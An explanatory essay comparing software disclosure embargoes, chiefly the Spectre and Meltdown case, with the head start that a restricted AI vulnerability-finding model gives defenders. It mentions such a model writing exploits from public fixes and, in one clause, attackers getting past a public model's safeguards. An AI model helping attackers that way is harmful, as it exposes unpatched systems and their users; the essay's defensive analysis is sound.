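# Security disclosure embargoes as precedents for using a closed AI model's lead in defence

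## What a disclosure embargo is, and what a closed AI model's lead is

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that lets someone get round its security. When a researcher finds a serious one in a widely used product, the researcher and the product's makers often agree to keep it secret for some weeks or months, so that a fix exists before attackers learn of it. This is a disclosure embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has worked on such cases for more than thirty years, defines an embargo in its *Embargo Principles* as an informal agreement among peers to publish nothing about a flaw until some future point.

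In 2026 some AI developers began to hold back models in a similar way. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, reports that in April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human help, and gave access only to selected partners. Attackers without access have to wait until they can get a comparable model, most reliably one they can download and run themselves. Defenders with access can use that time. Software security has decades of experience with such delays, some of it bad, and the question is how much of that experience applies to AI models.

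### The life of one flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a library that web servers use to encrypt traffic and reports it to the vendor. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, drafted a definition for cases with many parties in which the vendor is whoever developed the product or is responsible for maintaining it. That can be a large corporation or three volunteers. If dozens of products contain the library, the researcher may go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a neutral body that passes reports among finders and vendors. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, judges how bad it is, and then develops and tests a fix. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), given to a US Senate committee on CERT/CC's behalf, lists public awareness as the last phase. In this phase, the fix is released with an advisory that describes the flaw and explains why owners should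 install the update. Owners may install it then or put it off.

Attackers can attack at any of these points. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* therefore separates two events that an older model combined: the day an exploit (a working method of attack) becomes public in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the day somebody observes an actual attack. Neither implies the other, since an attacker with a private exploit has good reason to keep it private. A flaw that attackers use before a fix is public is called a zero-day.

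The order of the remaining events depends on who installs the fix. When a vendor runs the software on its own servers, it can install the fix everywhere and tell the public afterwards. When customers run the software, they have to learn that a fix exists before they can install it, and attackers also get whatever the customers get. CERT/CC says a vendor can sometimes install a fix on customers' machines without announcing it, but considers this unlikely.

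An embargo covers only part of this history. It begins when the parties accept it, so a researcher may already have known about the flaw for some time. It must have an exact end date and time, normally a few days to a few months away, and the parties may not keep extending it to put off publication forever. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* specifies that an embargo covers exploits as well as descriptions. An embargo is not a contract and carries no legal penalty. Any participant may leave at any time, but will have a worse reputation in the next case.

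CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* forbids a new embargo once the public knows of the flaw, an exploit is public, or there is evidence of attacks. If the secret comes out during an embargo, the embargo is "effectively moot", in CERT/CC's words, and everyone should publish whatever advice they have, finished or not.

CERT/CC's example of a proper stopping point for an embargo is the day when a reasonable quorum of vendors has finished developing fixes, whether or not those fixes have been installed. Manion puts the end of the whole process later, when updates have been widely deployed. The time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap, and the share of affected machines that have the fix at a given date is coverage. The vulnerability is no longer secret during the patch gap. Even a fix released without explanation reveals something about the flaw,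 because people can compare the old and new versions of the software and see what changed. An embargo that runs exactly to plan can therefore end with coverage close to zero, unless the vendor installs the fix itself or the big operators got it early.

### Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown

Two embargoes serve as the main historical cases, and the flaws behind them were very different. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web traffic. One computer could send another a short "heartbeat" message along with its length, and the receiver was supposed to send the same message back. Versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f never checked the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent many more, and receive up to 64 kibibytes of whatever else was in the receiver's memory. This could include passwords, session cookies and the server's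 private keys. Estimates at the time put about half a million trusted web servers at risk, some 17% of the total.

Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, were flaws in processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory, and an attacker's program can use those traces to infer data it has no right to read. The processor makers concerned were Intel, AMD and Arm. Manion listed passwords, encryption keys and private documents among the data at risk, and thought users of shared cloud machines were particularly exposed. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reported reading the entire memory address space of a victim program written for the test, and showed that JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser,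 could also carry out such attacks.

A missing length check in one library is easy to fix. The processor flaws generally required both new microcode (the low-level instructions inside the chip) and operating system changes, and Manion told the senators that fully resolving most of these flaws would require new chip designs.

### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

Embargoes are part of a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker and publishes it at an agreed time or after a deadline, commonly 90 days. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as today's de facto practice. It replaced two earlier policies, publishing everything immediately and never publishing, which both had able defenders.

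Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, made the best-known case for immediate publication. Keeping a flaw secret helps only if attackers cannot discover it on their own and software companies will spend time and money fixing flaws that nobody has heard of. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, he argued against both assumptions. In a later essay, *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (Schneier, 2008), he added a third assumption behind secrecy, that suppressed research will not leak. He also sided with a Dutch court that had traced the chipmaker NXP's losses to the sale of a flawed chip, not to the article describing the flaw. On this view, publication also helps customers, who otherwise have only the vendor's word for how secure a product is.

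Vendors disagreed. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing flaws "information anarchy" that armed attackers. Schneier (2001) reported this view in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* and argued against it. Manion testified, in calmer terms, that telling the public about a problem without supplying a defence increases the attackers' advantage.

Culp objects to the timing and detail of disclosure. Rescorla (2004) argues more radically, in the mailing-list post *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that a finder may do best never to tell anyone. He reasons that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and keeps quiet, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it until attackers find it themselves or a well-meaning researcher discloses it. His longer paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, disputes the usual reply that public embarrassment forces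 vendors to write better software, because he found no good data to support it. According to the abstract, in his *Paper announcement*, the records he studied could not rule out that people keep finding bugs in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, fixing the known bugs leaves the program about as full of holes as before, and there is no reason to think that disclosure lowers the total cost of intrusions.

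Schneier and Rescorla mostly disagree about how likely an attacker is to find a flaw that a friendly researcher has already found. Secrecy hides the flaw only from the owners of the machines if that chance is high, but publication is the main danger if the chance is very low. An embargo is a bet that the chance is small over a few months and too large to ignore over several years. The deadline addresses Schneier's other worry, because a vendor that knows the publication date has a reason to finish the fix.

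*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) favours coordination, as one would expect from CERT/CC, which is itself a coordinator. It cites earlier research for the view that neither extreme is socially optimal and calls coordination a reasonable balance. It also acknowledges the strongest objection to its position, that adversaries can discover and exploit a flaw however well the participants cooperate.

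Governments may also keep a flaw secret because they want to use it, a reason Rescorla did not rely on. After Heartbleed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel wrote in *Heartbleed* (2014) that disclosing a vulnerability can mean giving up a chance to collect crucial intelligence, a passage that Route Fifty's *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?* (2014) quoted at length. He also described the government's procedure as "biased toward responsibly disclosing" what it finds. This kind of secrecy is not an embargo, because nobody is preparing a fix and it has no end date.

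### The lead of a closed model

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer decides who may use it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot then withdraw the parameters or watch what people do with them. Lbath and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers of access: available only inside the organisation that built them, available to selected partners, available to anyone who signs up, and open-weight.

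A closed model's lead is the time from the day it first has some capability to the day the first open-weight model has a comparable one. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months. The defensive window is the part of a lead, or of an embargo, in which defenders can act on something that attackers do not yet have. It is usually shorter than the full lead or embargo. For example, months in which a model sits unused inside the laboratory count towards the lead but do not help a hospital protect its servers. The window can also close early, for instance if attackers steal the model, or if they can sign up for a public model that is nearly as good and get past its safeguards.

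A disclosure embargo and a closed model's lead both give some defenders a head start on attackers, which ends whether or not the defenders have finished. An embargo gives them early knowledge of a flaw, while a lead gives them early use of a model that finds flaws. In both cases, someone has to choose who gets early access, each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, and outsiders may find the same flaw or develop a comparable model independently. Fixes are of little use if nobody has installed them by the time the head start ends.

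The analogy is weak because an embargo hides one flaw, while a lead withholds the ability to find many. A successful embargo ends with its flaw fixed, but when a lead ends, every flaw the defenders missed is still unfixed and attackers gain the means to look for it. How bad that is depends on Rescorla's old question of whether finding bugs ever uses them up, which Lbath and colleagues still consider open. They also point out that coordinated disclosure assumes discovery is scarce enough that a second finder is unlikely to appear before the fix, and a widely available model with this skill undermines that assumption. A lead also has no agreed end date, since the developer of the open-weight model that ends it has made no promise to anyone.

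The two periods also overlap, which complicates the comparison. After a restricted model finds a flaw, someone still has to report it to a vendor, usually under a separate embargo, and the fix then has to go through the patch gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lead lasts eight months. The model finds a flaw at the end of month two, the vendor releases a fix three months later, and the owner of a certain server takes another four months to install it. The flaw becomes public with the fix at the end of month five, but the server stays vulnerable until the end of month nine. In that ninth month, attackers also have a model comparable to the one that found the flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could write exploits for browser engines within hours when it started from public fixes, so that month may be by far the most dangerous.

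The value of a defensive window therefore depends on three things, for both embargoes and leads. The first is how long the secret is actually kept, which may differ from any agreed schedule. The second is who gets to use the time and whether they can repair anything. The third is how many of the affected machines have the fix when the window closes.

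## Who is told before the public, and who is left out

Whoever finds a flaw chooses whom to tell first, usually someone who can change the faulty part. The owner of that part then decides who else needs to know. Google's Project Zero, the research team that reported Spectre and Meltdown, works this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Google told Congress that it notifies the companies whose products are at fault and lets them decide whether to tell anyone else, including governments. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reported that Matt Linton of Google's incident response team likewise said the chipmakers "owned the embargo", speaking on a panel at the 2018 Black Hat security conference.

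In his Senate testimony, Manion described an order of notification that follows the supply chain. The vendors of the original part hear first, which for Spectre and Meltdown meant Intel, AMD and Arm. Vendors whose products depend on that part hear next, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple with their operating systems. Occasionally a third group hears too, which can include large cloud companies and the organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A coordinator may tell vendors that refuse long embargoes only shortly before publication, and may not tell a vendor at all if it doesn't trust that vendor to cooperate. Manion thought this might have happened with Spectre and Meltdown.

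Every recipient accepts some restriction in return for early notice. CERT/CC describes an informal promise among peers, but Intel used contracts, so a company that broke its promise could face legal action as well as damage to its reputation. In a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Intel (2018) wrote that its customers had received details under an agreement to keep them confidential until 9 January 2018, the planned publication date. Intel also gave customers only the details they needed to apply the mitigations, which are changes that reduce the danger without necessarily removing the flaw.

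### Spectre and Meltdown, June to December 2017

The companies' letters, the Senate testimony and two conference panels together give most of the dates on which people joined the circle:

- 1 June: Project Zero reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm.
- By about 11 June: Arm tells its "architecture partners", companies that design their own processors to Arm's specification and therefore had to check their own designs. The date comes from Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, given to the Senate by Arm's chief marketing officer.
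- Mid-July: Google's own incident response team joins, 45 days after the first reports. The chipmakers had assumed that Jann Horn, the Project Zero researcher, had already told the right people at Google, according to TechTarget.
- Late October: Microsoft tells the other companies that it has built a working attack through a web browser. Until then the joint effort had not covered browsers.
- Around the same time: maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, join. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, had tried to get them in, and particularly those responsible for Intel and AMD processors. Edge (2018), in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, reported this from a panel held that January.
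- Early November: the chipmakers, the researchers and a small group of vendors meet face to face.
- End of November: Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, gets official notice.
- Late December: the security team of FreeBSD, a free operating system, receives a briefing under a non-disclosure agreement. Tetlow (2018), in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, announced this on the team's behalf and said that the late notice had delayed its fixes.

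Other notifications have no public date. Microsoft told several antivirus makers in advance, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. They had good reason to want the notice, since Manion listed antivirus failures among the side effects of the Windows updates. AMD told nobody else, according to Tom's Hardware's account of its letter.

The flaws became public on 3 January 2018, six days early, after outsiders noticed operating system developers preparing patches. By then, the chipmakers had known for about 31 weeks, the kernel maintainers for about ten, Red Hat for about five, and FreeBSD for about eleven days. Much of this difference in notice had little to do with secrecy itself. Google lost six weeks to a misunderstanding about who had told whom, although one of its own employees had helped discover the flaws.

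Linton told the Black Hat audience that Google tries to use objective criteria for whom to notify. In this case they covered maintainers of operating systems and virtualisation software, chip designers, and developers of kernel drivers that interact with speculation (the processor running predicted instructions early). Christopher Robinson of Red Hat had a simpler rule, that anyone who can add value should be included. FreeBSD already qualified under either rule in June, so the criteria don't explain why it wasn't told until December.

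### The coordinator and the US government

None of the seven companies that the House committee questioned about Meltdown and Spectre (Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) told CERT/CC or US-CERT about the flaws before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. US-CERT was the Department of Homeland Security's team for warning the public about such flaws. CERT/CC learned of the case, perhaps the largest involving multiple vendors so far, from the public announcement.

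An official at Homeland Security said that its staff had also learned of the chip flaws from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency "did not know about these flaws". Both statements appear in *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. Homeland Security's first public guidance then linked to an advisory stating that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws. This was nearly accurate but impractical for organisations with many computers, and the department later told people to install the patches. With a few days to prepare, it might have given usable guidance from the start.

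At a Senate commerce committee hearing on 11 July 2018, the chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication and that Intel had declined to testify, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat, called the lack of notice "baffling and also inexcusable". MeriTalk also reports that Arm claimed to have told the government in advance, but according to Kim's written testimony, Arm did not do so for the original flaws. It did for Variant 4, a related flaw that emerged later in 2018, which may explain the discrepancy.

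Kim attributed the original silence to the flaws' complexity, which made them "a very, very unprecedented event", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). This explanation is weak, because complexity had not stopped Arm from telling some customers within ten days. Manion told the senators that the delay was "probably too long" and that he was "stumped" as to why the industry had not told the government promptly, as it usually did.

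His written testimony is milder. He considered the whole process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the big providers had protected many users at once, but he thought the companies had gone too far to prevent a leak. He thought they could at least have reduced the surprise by telling the US government sooner, and possibly other governments.

Intel disagreed that wider notice would have helped. The House committee had asked whether anyone had studied the embargo's effect on critical infrastructure such as healthcare and energy. Intel answered that industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery, seldom run untrusted code and so were probably at low risk. It added that telling the people who maintain such equipment early would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have raised the risk of a leak. This is reasonable for control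 systems, but it leaves out a hospital's ordinary servers. It also considers only the time needed to develop a fix, and the people who install fixes need time too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter to CERT/CC in which Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk.

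Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider ways to require the government's suppliers to notify Homeland Security promptly. Thune preferred that industry change without a law. He said several companies had told the government about newer variants more than a month before publication, which was some sign that industry had changed.

### Did Chinese companies know first?

The Journal's report that Chinese companies heard before the US government caused much of the anger at the hearing. The evidence is strongest for Lenovo, the computer maker, whose spokeswoman said it had worked with processor and operating system partners before 3 January. For Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, Fox Business cites one unnamed person familiar with the company, and Alibaba's cloud unit would not comment on when it had heard. Thune said at the hearing that "some Chinese manufacturers including Huawei" had known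 before publication, but MeriTalk's report of his remarks does not identify who told Huawei.

So at least one Chinese company, and probably several, knew before Homeland Security and the NSA. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew too. He inferred this from general practice, saying that the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Security researchers told the Journal there was no evidence that anyone had misused the information. Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement, and Alibaba called the idea that it might have passed anything on "speculative and baseless".

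Intel named no customers in its answer to Congress. It wrote that it makes components and needs computer makers and cloud providers to deliver updates to users, so before the leak it told only companies that could help protect users. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak happened before it did.

The first part of this answer is fairly good. Lenovo sells computers with Intel processors and has to supply updates to their owners, which Homeland Security cannot do. Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". The second part is weaker, because Intel had still not briefed the US government on 3 January. Its plan would have given officials at most six days' notice of flaws it had known about for seven months. The leak explains why officials got no notice, but Intel had already decided to tell them late.

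Briefings planned for just before publication can fail if a flaw becomes public early. Manion mentioned a Microsoft programme that gives qualified governments advance notice of flaws, normally five days before publication. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, so a government relying on that schedule would have had no warning. Manion also acknowledged that there is no obvious rule for which governments to tell, a difficulty the senators mostly passed over. Governments are both customers and regulators, and vendors say they must treat them fairly. He raised the possibility of a formal group of national response teams that would agree to keep the embargo and limit how they share the information, though he expected some vendors to be wary of any government involvement.

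### Small cloud companies and volunteer projects

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could announce soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, but smaller competitors using processors from the same manufacturers could not. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, in the Fox Business report. "We're scrambling." DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January.

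Katie McLaughlin worked at Divio, a small company that hosts websites for clients. Divio also learned of the flaws when the embargo broke. On the panel that Edge covered, she said her team had switched off access to many functions, so sites stayed up but nobody could change them, and had moved some services to Amazon regions that already ran patched kernels. Three weeks later the company was still not fully back to normal. She did not think the emergency measures would scale, and noted that Divio hosts nothing that lives depend on.

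Large cloud companies have a sound claim to early notice, because unrelated customers run programs on the same machines and one update protects many of them. But small cloud companies have the same kind of customers and the same exposure. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel, objected that giving such information only to the largest providers puts everyone else at a competitive disadvantage. An AI company that selects partners for a restricted model likewise gives them a commercial advantage over others.

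Volunteer projects were worse off still, since they often have no commercial relationship that might bring them to a chipmaker's attention. FreeBSD, one of the BSD family of free operating systems, was told before release, though late. Warner wrote in a mailing-list post, *Spectre & Meltdown*, that the other BSDs and OpenSolaris found out on release. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer on the panel, attributed the late notice to the hardware vendors' fear of early disclosure, not to malice.

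Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, objected that DragonFly BSD got no notice. He wrote that it had fixes within about 48 hours, which implied that without the embargo it could have had them "5 months and 29 days sooner". This overstates his case, because by January DragonFly's developers could read the published research and Linux's patches, neither of which existed in July. Publishing a fix that summer would also have shown attackers where to look while nearly everyone else was unprotected. His complaint is fair for the last weeks of the embargo, when the developers could have prepared a fix in private and released it with the others. He also pointed out that even if BSD systems are one per cent of the market, the flaws affected almost all of them.

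### Insiders who could not talk to each other

Even people who were told early could not always work together. At first the chipmakers dealt with each vendor separately, an arrangement known as hub-and-spoke, so the vendors could not easily share what they knew. The chipmakers hardly talked to one another either. "Up until then, we were all afraid to talk to one another," Linton said of the period before the November meeting, according to TechTarget. Inside Google, Cook had to put colleagues through an awkward approval process before he could discuss the flaws with them.

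At the meeting, a Google engineer explained Retpoline, Google's software defence against one form of Spectre, to Microsoft and other vendors. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, considered the meeting a turning point. Red Hat, Robinson's employer, was not yet included. After it joined, Robinson had to be "very vocal" to bring in other commercial Linux companies, whose engineers then helped develop the fixes.

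Microsoft later told Congress in a letter that complicated cases can require a "shared-bus" model, in which the affected companies talk directly through calls, meetings and private mailing lists. In the CERT/CC slides *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Tyzenhaus (2018) quotes the letter and concedes that hub-and-spoke "does not scale". She proposes replacing it with a private shared workspace where a vendor that joins late can read the whole earlier discussion.

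The restrictions probably made the fixes worse. Linux developers could prepare the main Meltdown patch in public because it had another plausible purpose. They could not do this for Spectre, because the words "speculative execution" would have revealed the flaw. Corbet said that once the embargo broke, the Spectre patches were clearly in poor shape and some did not fix what they claimed to fix. Isolation may not be the only cause, since the flaws were also hard and the disclosure came early, but software that few people are allowed to read gets little review. Some people at the conference said they were still forbidden to name the vulnerabilities three weeks after they became public.

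Intel handled its next big flaw, L1TF (L1 Terminal Fault), differently from Meltdown and Spectre. L1TF, published in August 2018, let an attacker read data from a processor's fastest cache. Thomas Gleixner, a senior Linux kernel maintainer who had worked on both cases, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018) that Intel informed the kernel developers "halfways early" and allowed all the parties involved to talk to each other. The developers had no suitable channel, so they set up an encrypted mailing list, which made something like normal kernel development possible. Getting some key people admitted was still a nuisance, and there was not enough capacity for review and testing. Gleixner nevertheless called the handling of L1TF workable compared with "the whole Meltdown/Spectre mess".

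Gleixner concluded that whoever controls the embargo must tell the developers everything in time and must not restrict who may talk to whom. He compares only two cases, and the second may have gone better partly because everyone had recent practice. But Intel controlled the embargo in both, so the improvement shows how much depended on Intel's choices. Gleixner also warned that a formal process would not remove the problems that come with working under embargo. For example, the kernel's automatic testing services would need a way to test code that must stay secret.

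The kernel developers adopted a formal process in 2019 and included it in the kernel's documentation. A vendor contacts a small hardware security team, which opens an encrypted mailing list for that case. The vendor is expected to list the other organisations that already know about the flaw or should know, so that experts can find one another. The team offers a memorandum of understanding instead of non-disclosure agreements, because it is not a formal body and cannot legally sign them. The process puts Gleixner's two conditions in writing before the next flaw is found, although a chipmaker can still choose not to contact the team.

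### Lists that exist before the flaw does

A standing list settles in advance some of the argument over who is told early. The best-known example in open-source software is linux-distros, a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux distributions (the organisations that package Linux and deliver updates to its users). An applicant needs users outside its own organisation, at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws, and a trusted person to vouch for it. Members may use what they learn only to prepare fixes, and an embargo can last at most 14 days.

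That limit would have kept Spectre and Meltdown off the list for almost the entire embargo. With publication planned for 9 January, the chipmakers could not have used the list before 26 December, roughly when FreeBSD was told and about four weeks after Red Hat was. A list like this suits a flaw that a few engineers can fix in days. For processor flaws, it could have served only as the last stage, giving smaller distributions two weeks to test patches that others had written. The leak would have cut those two weeks to eight days, but even that would have helped, since many of these distributions got no advance notice at all.

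FIRST, an international association of security response teams, takes a looser approach. Its guidelines for disclosure among many parties, written with the NTIA, appeared in June 2017, the month the chipmakers first heard of the flaws. They recommend practices such as building relationships beforehand, communicating clearly and using a coordinator where appropriate, but let the people running each case decide whom to tell. When the House committee asked Intel which standards it had followed, Intel mentioned FIRST only for its system of scoring how severe a flaw is. It also cited CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure, though it had not told CERT/CC about the flaws before they became public. Manion thought existing guidance already covered early notice to governments and only needed applying, but voluntary guidance evidently does little when the owner of the flaw prefers to tell few people.

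### A small circle or a wide one

The argument for telling few people is that each additional person might leak the secret. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, said in Duo's *New Process Needed for Disclosing Hardware Flaws* that "more people were told than could keep a secret", and defenders could have ended up knowing too little to protect themselves while attackers knew enough to attack. Cook raised the possibility of the secret coming out in July, which would have left everyone without fixes for months, including users of the companies that had kept quiet.

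Manion advised that broader cases require shorter embargoes. Manion gave no numbers, but an invented example shows why. Suppose each organisation told about a flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. Fifty organisations would then keep the secret for six months with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. For two hundred organisations, the probability falls to 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. Shortening their embargo to six weeks would bring it back to 74%. Real leaks don't follow such a regular pattern, and outsiders may discover a flaw by reading a patch even if no insider leaks it.

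CERT/CC's own record is the best evidence for telling more organisations before the public. CERT/CC usually notifies more vendors and other organisations than the chipmakers did. In thirty years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, and none by the three US government teams that deal with such reports. Most of those flaws were far less interesting than one in nearly every modern processor, so the record probably understates the risk of a leak in a case this large. Manion doubted that such a case could stay secret through a long embargo.

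The group told early was also much larger than the exclusions suggest. Doerr was amazed that the secret had lasted more than six months with "thousands of people working on this across the industry". Adding a few BSD developers or CERT/CC analysts to those thousands would have added very little risk. But every excluded group can say the same about itself, and admitting all the small cloud companies would have added a lot. The better argument for admitting CERT/CC or FreeBSD is that each can pass help on to many others.

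Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on Edge's panel, argued that governments that spy on the industry's communications probably learned of the flaws when the insiders did, so it would have been better to let the whole community work on fixes in the open. He had no direct evidence of this. Even if he was right, publishing in June would also have informed criminals who could not intercept Intel's email. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to the length of the embargo than to having one at all.

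Timing resolves part of the disagreement. Early in an embargo, a leak exposes everyone and outsiders can contribute little, so it makes sense to tell only a small group who can write fixes. Once the fixes are nearly ready, a leak does less damage, and the main need is for more organisations to test and install them. Intel widened its group in roughly this way but took the last step too late. In the first round, Arm told its "implementation partners", which manufacture chips from Arm's finished designs, only in January 2018, reasoning that it would write the mitigations for them. It then changed its practice. For Variant 4, Kim testified, the affected partners got about a month's notice so they could put the mitigations in place before publication.

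Any choice of timing leaves someone exposed. Telling only a small group before publication protects the customers of large companies first, but small clouds, volunteer-run systems and slow-moving institutions such as hospitals can't start protecting their users until publication day. Telling more organisations too early puts all of these people at risk, because nobody has a finished fix to give them.

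## How an embargo leaks

The Spectre and Meltdown embargo ended six days early, mainly because outsiders could watch Linux developers preparing the fixes. The kernel's code and most of the discussion about it are public, and the fix for Meltdown was too big to go unnoticed.

A processor uses a page table to translate a program's memory addresses into locations in physical memory. For speed, Linux kept the kernel's own memory in every program's page table, marked as off limits, but Meltdown let programs read it anyway. The fix, called page-table isolation, gives each program a second page table that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. Developers had a legitimate public reason to want this, because in June 2017 researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had proposed it, under the name KAISER, as a defence against attacks that reveal where the kernel sits in memory. Flashpoint's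 *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (2018) notes that the Graz group later turned out to be among Meltdown's discoverers.

### October 2017 to 4 January 2018

The first isolation patches for Linux appeared at the end of October. By 4 December the series had grown to 60 parts, and the public message *x86/mm/kpti* (2017) lists people at Amazon, Intel, Arm and Graz among its recipients. On 14 December, according to Flashpoint, Amazon emailed its cloud customers about a wave of reboots on 5 January to fix a security issue.

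On 16 December, Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over what enters the kernel, wrote in *x86 Page Table Isolation (PTI) syscall entry code preparatory patches* (2017) that he liked most of the patches but wanted to wait until after the next test release, because the previous ones had all been broken. He merged them just after that release, when normally only important fixes get in. Corbet (2017), in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, drew attention to this on 20 December. He wrote that developers would ordinarily debate such a fundamental change for years, especially one that made computers about 5% slower, and that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

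Edge reported that Kees Cook, who was inside the embargo, later summed up the outsiders' reasoning as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". Torvalds was less happy than Cook's summary suggests, but his public complaints were about the timing and the way the patches had been put together, and he did not mention the slowdown in that message.

One insider, an AMD engineer, also gave a more direct clue in a message to the kernel mailing list. The security consultant Jake Williams said the message "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities". He said in SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* that the wording was either intentional or unbelievably careless.

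On 1 January, a blogger who professed little interest in security spent a few hours putting the clues together in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (python sweetness, 2018). The blogger found the official explanation too weak, because a new way to locate hidden memory came out every six months or so without causing panic. Someone had also removed some comments from the code, and the main documentation was missing. The kernel turned the change on at start-up only if it found an affected processor, as it did for a famous old Pentium bug, which suggested a hardware fault. Microsoft had begun making a similar change to Windows in November. The presence of Amazon and Google staff on the emails suggested a danger to cloud machines that several customers share.

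From this the blogger concluded that apparently all modern processors had an embargoed flaw that only new hardware could fully fix. One guess, that it involved Rowhammer (a way of corrupting memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells), was wrong. The favourite guess, an attack on hypervisors (the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart), was close. Two days later, Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) confirmed that an attacker in one virtual machine could read another's memory.

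Some defenders outside the embargo also noticed the kernel patches. Marty Puranik, who runs the cloud company Atlantic.net, told Dubois for *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement* (2018) that this was how his staff had learned of the problem, though they thought it was a single bug.

On 2 January, The Register, a technology news site, published what outsiders collectively knew. The next day, according to SearchSecurity, people began circulating demonstration code. Intel issued a statement, saying it was doing so because of inaccurate press reports, and Google published the details, saying the growing speculation raised the risk of attacks. By 4 January, Fortune (2018) reported, several programmers had shown working demonstrations.

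Edge dates the end of the embargo to 4 January, but most accounts give 3 January. Time zones probably explain the difference. Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory 254* (2018) is timestamped 22:30 UTC on 3 January, which was 9:30 the next morning in Sydney, where the panel Edge covered took place. Cook told that panel the embargo broke six days early, which is correct only if counted from 3 to 9 January.

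The advisory also explains that the date changed because one of the issues had become public. Outsiders had worked out roughly what Meltdown was, but not Spectre, and the insiders published both together. They may not have had much choice, because once many people were looking at speculative execution, someone would probably have found Spectre within days.

### What the lost six days cost

On 3 January, the developers of Xen, a hypervisor that many cloud companies used, had no protection to offer against either variant of Spectre. For Meltdown, they could suggest running virtual machines in a different mode, but the tool that older machines needed for this was still a few days from release. They believed Arm processors were affected, but Arm had not given them a firm answer. The developers blamed the new schedule for not having the tool or Arm's answer. They did not blame it for the lack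 of Spectre fixes, and they had no fix in progress for one of the variants, so six more days would have solved only part of their problem.

Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, had known about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws since November and had worked through Christmas. On 4 January it still had no finished kernels, and Kirkland (2018), in *Ubuntu Updates for the Meltdown / Spectre Vulnerabilities*, promised them by the 9th. Ubuntu users therefore faced up to five days with the flaws public and no update. Puranik said many others were still testing because they thought they had until the 9th.

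The companies also contradicted one another. Google said Intel, AMD and Arm processors were affected. AMD, according to Neowin, said its own were unaffected, and Intel denied that its processors had a flaw. Some of this confusion came from treating several flaws as one. Xen's developers listed both Intel and AMD as vulnerable to the two Spectre variants but only Intel as vulnerable to Meltdown. With a few more days, the companies might have produced a clearer joint statement. Intel would probably still have objected to the word "flaw", since customers began suing it within days.

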